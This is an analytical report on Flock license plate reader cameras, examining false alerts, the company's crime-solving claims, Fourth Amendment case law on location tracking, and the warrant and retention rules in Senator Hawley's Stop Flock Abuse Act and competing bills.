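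Police recovered 337 stolen cars through these alerts, about two for every car wrongly listed as stolen. Officers recorded no action for 4,575 of the 5,911 different plates that set off alerts, and some of those cars may also have been listed by mistake, so the ratio is not a reliable error rate. The inspector general cautioned that the data were not a complete or accurate measure of what officers did.

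The department let its Flock agreement lapse after the review, which made the 161 cars look like Flock's failure. Biometric Update reported that Flock called the decision a pause. Within days the police were negotiating a new contract, according to the office of the Los Angeles council member for District 13.

### How many crimes the cameras help solve

Thomas told Solman that Flock helps solve 800,000 to a million crimes a year, or 20 to 25 percent of reported crime in America. If he is right, senators might reasonably tolerate many false alerts.

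The latest evidence for the claim is a survey of Flock's own customers, described in Flock Safety's *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026). Nearly 700 police agencies responded. Those that tracked cases involving Flock gave counts, and the others estimated a percentage. Flock weighted the answers by each agency's crime figures, so large departments counted for more, and extrapolated to all its customers. It concluded that its technology had assisted in 20 percent of the cases its customers solved.

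Twenty percent of solved crimes is a much smaller number than 20 percent of reported crimes, because police never solve most crimes. Flock estimates that its customers cover a little over 40 percent of the country's crime. Out of 1,000 reported crimes, about 400 would happen in places with Flock, and police there would solve fewer than 200. If Flock assisted in a fifth of those, it would have helped solve fewer than 40 of the 1,000, or under 4 percent.

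The larger figure, about a million, counts investigations that Flock "supported". It includes cases still open, help to neighboring police departments, and the use of drones. Flock estimated it from the survey, federal crime data, its own search records and several assumptions. The company calls the results "directional estimates rather than audited totals", a caveat missing from Thomas's version.

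A more basic weakness of the survey is that a department can truthfully say Flock assisted in a case because a detective ran a plate, even if a witness or fingerprint would have solved it anyway. Departments that like the product may also have been more willing to answer. Flock checked that the agencies in its sample were similar to its customers in population size, but that does not rule out this bias.

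Flock Safety's *10% of Reported Crime in the U.S. Is Solved Using Flock Technology* (2024) claimed that the company helps solve 700,000 crimes a year. Johnny Nhan, one of two academics who oversaw the study, later said he "would have done things much differently", according to 404 Media's *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*. He had found police records too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistical analysis.

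Mourtgos and Adams produced better evidence by comparing 216 police agencies that installed fixed plate readers with a control group of about 1,800. Flock supplied the installation data but did not pay for the research, according to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026). In the year after the cameras went live, car theft fell about 11 percent relative to the control group. Other property crime did not fall as much, which makes it more likely that the cameras caused the drop in car theft.

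Police also solved about 16 percent more car thefts by arrest, but that increase began before the cameras were switched on, so it cannot all be due to them. Police nationwide cleared only 8.2 percent of car thefts by arrest in 2023, and a 16 percent increase on that rate would mean solving roughly one more theft in every hundred.

The study found no detectable increase in the share of stolen cars that police recovered, although the typical recovery came about six hours sooner. In Flock's survey, 42 percent of agencies said Flock had been involved in recovering at least half of their stolen cars. Both results can be true if the cameras mostly help police find cars they would have recovered anyway.

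The evidence against Flock from Atlanta, where the company is based, is weaker. *Flock, Ring and Atlanta's network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (Atlanta Community Press Collective, 2026) reports that the number of cameras linked to the city's surveillance program grew eightfold without a meaningful rise in the share of crimes solved. But many of those cameras do not read license plates, and nobody knows what share of crimes would have been solved without the cameras.

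The system's best-supported benefit is the 11 percent drop in car theft. That drop comes from having cameras on the road, and it does not show how much police gain from keeping data for long periods or searching it nationwide.

### The figures that would settle the rates

The most useful figure Hawley requested is how often alerts later turn out to be wrong. Flock would need to count misread plates separately from outdated lists, because better software fixes only the misreads. It would also need police to record what happened after each alert. In Los Angeles, the Axon software entered "no action taken" whenever an officer selected nothing, so even complete records could not have produced a reliable error rate.

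The records Hawley requested of every stop or arrest after a misidentification would help more in counting mistakes like the one that put Isaacs in jail. Using court records and news reports, the Institute for Justice (2026) found at least 27 cases since 2018 of errors involving plate readers. Flock and its customers may know of others that never reached a court or a newspaper.

Even a full answer to Hawley's request for yearly counts of confirmed misuse would not show how common misuse is. The subcommittee would also need the total number of searches to calculate a rate. Flock should be able to supply that number, since it used its 2025 search volume to estimate how many investigations it had supported. Finding unnoticed misuse would require an outside auditor, who could check randomly chosen searches against case files. Milwaukee's Fire and Police Commission, which oversees the city's police,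 plans to audit a random sample of searches there.

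## Whether police should need a warrant

An audit can catch an improper search only after an officer has run it. Under a warrant requirement, the officer would first have to show a judge probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that the records contain evidence of a crime. Figueroa reported that any agency with a Flock contract can now search the database without a warrant, and senators at the September hearing said that this made Fourth Amendment violations likely.

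The courts will decide whether the Constitution already requires a warrant, but Congress could require one even if Flock wins every case. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that police need no warrant to record the phone numbers a person dials, and seven years later Congress required them to get a court order.

### What the Supreme Court decided about phones

Since the 1960s, courts have mostly decided whether something is a search under the Fourth Amendment by asking whether the police intruded on a "reasonable expectation of privacy". Police don't intrude on one by reading a single license plate on a public road, since anyone on the sidewalk can do the same. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court said that drivers also have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their trips from one place to another on public roads.

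The Court treated long records differently in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI suspected Timothy Carpenter of taking part in a string of store robberies and obtained his phone's location history from his wireless carriers without a warrant. The records covered 127 days and contained 12,898 location points, about 101 a day. The justices held, five to four, that obtaining the records was a search and that the government generally needed a warrant for such records. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the records gave police a detailed picture of a person's life and let them trace the past movements of people who were not suspects at the time.

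Roberts kept the ruling narrow. The Court held that obtaining seven days of phone records is a search, but it did not decide whether obtaining fewer days would be. It allowed for searches without a warrant in emergencies, and it said it was not questioning "conventional surveillance techniques and tools, such as security cameras". A plate reader is a camera that produces a location history, so each side can find support in the opinion.

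### How Hawley and Flock read the ruling

In his August letter, Hawley relied on the Court's view that a comprehensive record of past movements differs in kind from ordinary observation in public. At the hearing, he applied this view to the whole network, which he said was unique because the cameras are "all linked together, empowered and searchable by AI" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced*).

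An earlier case, *United States v. Jones* (2012), gives his reading some support. Police had tracked a man's Jeep by GPS for 28 days. The Court ruled against the government because officers had physically attached the device, but five justices wrote or joined opinions saying that tracking a car for that long can invade privacy even on public roads. So recording cars does not settle the matter in Flock's favor.

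Flock replies that more than 40 courts have not required a warrant for plate readers in public places. FBI Director Patel likewise sees no reasonable expectation of privacy in what the cameras collect. Those rulings are weak evidence of how the courts would treat a much denser network, because a judge usually rules on the records in one case. If police found a suspect's car on two or three cameras, the judge can approve that warrantless search without deciding whether police would need a warrant to reconstruct a month of someone's movements.

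*Flock ruffles feathers in Michigan*, an article from the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, describes the legal debate as a question of reasonable expectations of privacy in public spaces. That is the right question, but the answer may depend on whether police are searching for a car near one crime scene or for everywhere the car has been.

### Rulings on plate readers

The highest court in Massachusetts drew roughly that distinction in *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020). Police had used four cameras on the two bridges to Cape Cod to track a suspected drug dealer's crossings. The court held that this was not a search, because so few cameras revealed little about how he lived. But it added that enough cameras in enough places would invade a reasonable expectation of privacy.

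The leading case on a larger network comes from Norfolk, Virginia, which had installed more than 170 Flock cameras. Two drivers, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued with the help of the Institute for Justice, Alasdair Whitney's law firm. In February 2025 Judge Mark Davis refused to dismiss the case, finding it plausible under *Carpenter* that the system violated the drivers' expectations of privacy. In January 2026, after considering evidence about the cameras, he ruled for the city because he found that the system did not record enough to reveal all of the drivers' movements.

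Both rulings can be right, because Davis first had to assume that the drivers' description of the network was accurate and could later look at what it had recorded. Between February 19 and July 2, 2025, the cameras logged Schmidt's car 526 times and Arrington's 849 times, or about four and six times a day. Carpenter's phone had produced about 101 location points a day.

The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Norfolk, has already applied *Carpenter* to cameras. In 2021 it ruled against a Baltimore program in which planes photographed most of the city for up to 12 hours a day. The planes did not fly at night and people appeared only as dots, but the court held that police could still identify them by tracking them to homes and workplaces. That reasoning helps the Norfolk drivers, although a plane can follow a car for a whole trip, while Flock's cameras record it only at certain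 points.

The Supreme Court has never decided a case about license plate readers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, recently filed a brief arguing that Flock's warrantless mass surveillance is unconstitutional, according to the group's *Watching the Watchers*.

### When cameras become like phone tracking

A judge who wants to know how closely Flock's network tracks people needs, above all, a reliable count of its cameras. If the cameras photographed every registered vehicle equally often, each vehicle would appear a little over twice a day, which is far less than Norfolk recorded for the two drivers and less still than a phone company records. But the network may be larger than Flock says. Smalley reported that on the day of the hearing, the security researcher Joshua Michael published a map showing more than 170,000 Flock cameras, over 40 percent more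 than the company's figure of 120,000. Officials in St. Lucie County, Florida, also discovered 14 Flock cameras they had not known about.

A count of sightings can understate what cameras reveal. Many of a phone's 101 daily location points repeat the same place because its owner is asleep or at a desk. A car appears on a camera only when it is moving, and the camera's exact position is known. The records in *Carpenter* could at best place a phone within an area of an eighth of a square mile. Six well-placed sightings could show that someone left home, drove to a clinic and came back.

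On the other hand, as Roberts wrote in *Carpenter*, people regularly leave their vehicles but carry their phones all the time. A camera also records the car, not who is driving it. In *Eyes on the Road*, a law review article that argues for stronger Fourth Amendment protection, Stolmack partly answers this by noting that vehicles are "a nearly inevitable fact of American life". Few Americans outside the largest cities can give up driving to avoid plate readers.

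The case for requiring a warrant also depends on how long records are kept. At Arrington's rate, a search of seven days of records would return about 44 sightings, and a search of 30 days about 190. Flock's new seven-day default therefore strengthens its legal position as well as its public image, since a shorter record is harder to call comprehensive. But a court could still require a warrant, because the Supreme Court found in *Carpenter* that seven days of records was enough to require one.

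Courts could let police look up a car's movements over a few hours without a warrant and require one for longer searches. Officers could follow such a rule easily enough if the software made them choose a time window first. But courts would need years of cases to settle how long a period a search can cover before police need a warrant, and the network would keep changing in the meantime. That is a good argument for setting the limit by statute.

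### The Institute for Justice's model bill

Whitney's firm, the Institute for Justice, has written a model statute, summarized in *The Protecting Everyone from Excessive Police Surveillance (PEEPS) Act*. Police would need a warrant before looking at a person's historical location information, unless an emergency made that impractical. Agencies could keep this information for only seven days and would face limits on sharing it with third parties. They would also have to record every access and train the officials who search it. The version released in September also limits the use of live data, Roll Call reported.

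The bill would leave the cameras in place. "We're not asking for you to turn the cameras off," Whitney told the senators.

A warrant rule would do the most to reduce personal misuse. An officer who now types "investigation" to look up a girlfriend's car would have to invent a crime and swear to it before a judge, which is riskier and much more trouble. Robert Frommer, a senior attorney at the Institute for Justice, said that abuses would continue unless police needed a warrant. By August the institute had counted more than 140 examples of misuse and other harm, according to its *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026).

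A warrant requirement would do less to prevent mistaken arrests. In Lindsey Isaacs's case, almost any judge would have let troopers search for a black Dodge Durango near the scene of a fatal crash.

A smaller case from Colorado might have turned out differently under a warrant rule. A police officer told a driver, Chrisanna Elser, that doorbell video and Flock records identified her as the thief of a $25 package. She had not taken it, and the charges were later dropped. Elser told state legislators in February that she opposed only the technology's misuse, not the technology itself, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers want limits on surveillance tech like Flock* (2026). If the officer had needed a warrant, he or she might have decided that a $25 theft did not justify applying for one and interviewed neighbors instead.

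Elser was supporting a bipartisan state bill that was also called the PEEPS Act. In a draft published by the Colorado General Assembly, its sponsors accepted that police and emergency services need "limited and clearly defined exceptions". The sponsors announced in April that the bill would not move forward in 2026, the Institute for Justice (2026) reported. Even before the summer's backlash, a warrant rule with exceptions for emergencies was too strict to pass in at least one legislature.

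### How much a warrant would slow police down

Police can object that a warrant requirement would slow them down. An officer can search Flock in seconds, and a suspect's car can cross a state line while the officer writes a warrant application and finds a judge.

Requiring a warrant may not delay police much, because many states let officers apply by phone or computer. In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), a Supreme Court case about blood tests for drunk drivers, Chief Justice Roberts noted in a separate opinion that some judges had received requests on an iPad and returned signed warrants in less than 15 minutes. That is fast enough for most burglary investigations, and the emergency exception should cover a kidnapping or a gunman on the run. Whitney's assurance that police could still find missing children depends on whether that exception is clear enough for officers to use without first consulting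 a lawyer.

The number of warrants also looks manageable. Flock estimates that it supported about a million investigations in a year, and it has more than 5,000 police departments as customers. If each investigation needed one warrant, the average department would apply for about 200 a year, or four a week. Large cities would need far more, and a complicated case might need several. But some of the million investigations might not have needed a warrant, because they involved drones or live alerts or would have qualified as emergencies.

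Probable cause is a harder problem than delay. If a witness wrote down a robber's plate, an officer can easily explain why the car's recent movements are evidence. Often, though, the witness remembers only a gray pickup with a roof rack, and police want to search for every such truck to find a suspect. The Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to describe specifically what police may search, and a request for all gray pickups in a county would cover mostly innocent people. A judge could limit the search to a few cameras and one hour. The summary of the model bill refers to "an individual's" location history, which fits a search for a known plate better than a search by description. Legislators who copy the bill should specify which rule applies to searches by description.

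### Hawley's Stop Flock Abuse Act

In August, Hawley based his argument on the Fourth Amendment and James Otis's fight against open-ended searches. None of the published descriptions of his bill mentions a warrant.

Smalley gives the fullest account of its provisions. An officer would need written approval before each search, and supervisors would regularly audit searches for warning signs. This goes further than Flock's case codes because someone else would have to agree to the search beforehand. But approval from a sergeant in the same department would be much weaker than a warrant. The sergeant may be the officer's friend, and no requirement to show probable cause appears in the published accounts.

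The bill would limit retention to 10 days. That is three days longer than the default Flock announced in August, but it would be a legal maximum instead of a setting each customer can change. At Flock's claimed 20 billion scans a month, the network would hold at most about 6.7 billion records, a third of the total if every customer kept records for 30 days. *Josh Hawley bill would keep drivers' Flock data from being sold* (Zeff, 2026) also lists indefinite storage among the practices the bill would end.

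Vendors and local governments could not sell driver data to private parties or share it with them, and outside vendors would have no access to it. These rules address Hawley's question about who was buying the data, but not the sharing between police departments that created what he called a national database. Unless the full text goes further, an officer in Texas could still search cameras in Illinois with written approval.

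The bill would also exempt driver data from public records requests. This would protect drivers from stalkers and nosy neighbors, who could otherwise ask a town for a car's movements. But a victim in Milwaukee discovered misuse through audit logs, and the exemption could prevent others from doing the same if it covers the plates listed in those logs. Hawley could avoid this by letting people see searches of their own plates.

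Finally, the data would have to be encrypted, and vendors could not equip the cameras with facial recognition. Flock says its cameras are not designed to scan faces, so the ban would change little for the company now but would prevent it from adding facial recognition later.

Congress can probably impose most of this. A 1994 law restricts how state motor vehicle offices disclose drivers' personal information, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in 2000. The rule on written approval may be easier to challenge, because it directs how local police run their investigations. Congress could instead require vendors to build the approval step into their software.

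It is less clear how far the bill has advanced. A senator introduces a bill by filing its text with the Senate, which gives it a number and normally sends it to a committee. Smalley and Zeff both wrote that Hawley had introduced the bill on September 30, and CBS News reported the same in its headline. But Hawley's office announced that day only that he "will introduce" it, and Hardin (2026), in *U.S. Senator Josh Hawley to introduce Stop Flock Abuse Act*, still used the future tense on October 4. None of these accounts includes a bill number or a cosponsor. The simplest explanation is that reporters treated the announcement as an introduction. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that a committee had voted on the bill.

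Flock did not respond to Smalley's request for comment. The company had already told Hawley that it favored a federal framework, and because it already has an auditing tool and a seven-day default, it could accept much of this one without major changes. Chad Marlow of the ACLU welcomed the bipartisan sponsorship but told Smalley that the only way to fully keep people safe from plate readers "is with a ban".

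### The competing bills

House members had introduced at least four bills on surveillance cameras by the time of Hawley's hearing. Those bills would mostly regulate federal agencies or federal funding, while Hawley would regulate the companies and the local police, who run most searches.

| Bill | Whom it binds | Warrant | Retention | Federal funds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop Flock Abuse Act (Hawley) | Vendors, local governments and police | None reported; written approval instead | 10 days at most | No limit reported |
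| Protection Against Mass Surveillance Act (Burchett) | Federal agencies; states and towns through funding | No, because it bars federal use altogether | Federal agencies must delete data within 30 days | None for state or local systems |
| Krishnamoorthi's bill | States, through transportation money | None reported | None reported | Some depend on a state ban, with exceptions |
| Flock-Off Act (Massie) | Federal agencies and recipients of federal money | None reported | None reported | None for the cameras or their data, with exceptions |
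| PRIVACY Act (Self) | Federal law enforcement | Yes, for state and local data, except in emergencies | None reported | Restricted |

Keith Self, a Texas Republican, has proposed the clearest warrant rule of the four. His bill would require federal law enforcement to get a warrant before searching data from state and local systems, according to his office's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces PRIVACY Act* (2026). It would have stopped federal agents from searching freely in Flock's 2025 pilot programs, but it would not have applied to the Milwaukee officer, who worked for a city.

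A bill from Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, would bar federal agencies from accessing the systems. The Washington Examiner's *Your car is being tracked without a warrant* explained that the bill, H.R. 9800, would also make any data they obtained anyway unusable in court. Agents would therefore have a strong reason to comply.

Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Eric Burlison of Missouri, both Republicans, are targeting federal funding. Police1's *Bipartisan ‘Flock-Off Act’ would block federal funding for ALPR systems* reported that their bill, H.R. 10221, would require federally funded cameras to be removed or shut off within 180 days, except those used for tolls or border security. A bill from Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Illinois Democrat who had pressed Flock about its logins, would withhold some transportation money from states unless they banned plate readers for everything except tolls,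 stolen vehicles and missing persons. Police in states with such a ban could not use the readers to look for a murder suspect, so his bill is stricter in that respect than the Institute for Justice's.

Massie also has a separate bill with Lauren Boebert, a Colorado Republican, called the Surveillance Accountability Act (H.R. 8470). It would require warrants for a wide range of government searches, including those of plate readers, cloud data and facial recognition systems, according to Biometric Update's *US bill would require warrants for digital surveillance, biometric searches*. That is closer to what Hawley argued in August than his own bill is. Representative Greg Steube, a Florida Republican, made the same demand, urging police to "GET A WARRANT", Webull reported.

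On October 2, two days after Hawley's announcement, Senators Bernie Sanders and Jeff Merkley and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Ban Flock Act. It would end federal use of plate readers and let people sue the federal government over privacy violations. States and towns would have to prohibit the cameras to keep receiving money from several departments, including Justice, Transportation, and Housing and Urban Development. According to Ludwig (2026), in *Progressives and Republicans Introduce Competing Bills to Rein In Flock Cameras*, Congress could later allow police to use the cameras for a specific purpose if they deleted the data after 48 hours.

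Despite its name, the act would not outlaw the cameras. The Washington Times (2026) had noted in August that no bill in Congress would ban Flock's cameras outright, and that was still true of this one, the strictest of the fall. Private businesses could keep the cameras, and so could any town willing to give up the federal money. But few cities could afford to lose housing and transportation money over a camera contract, so for most of them the act would be close to a ban.

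Republicans and Democrats thus agree that the network needs limits, but not on which ones. Smalley found that observers thought legislation had a real chance of passing, but it was unclear whether congressional leaders would make time for votes between the November elections and the end of the session. On December 2, two subcommittees of the House Judiciary Committee held a joint hearing on plate readers. EPIC reported that the witnesses included experts from the libertarian Cato Institute and New York University's Policing Project, and a person whom police had wrongly accused of stealing a package. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
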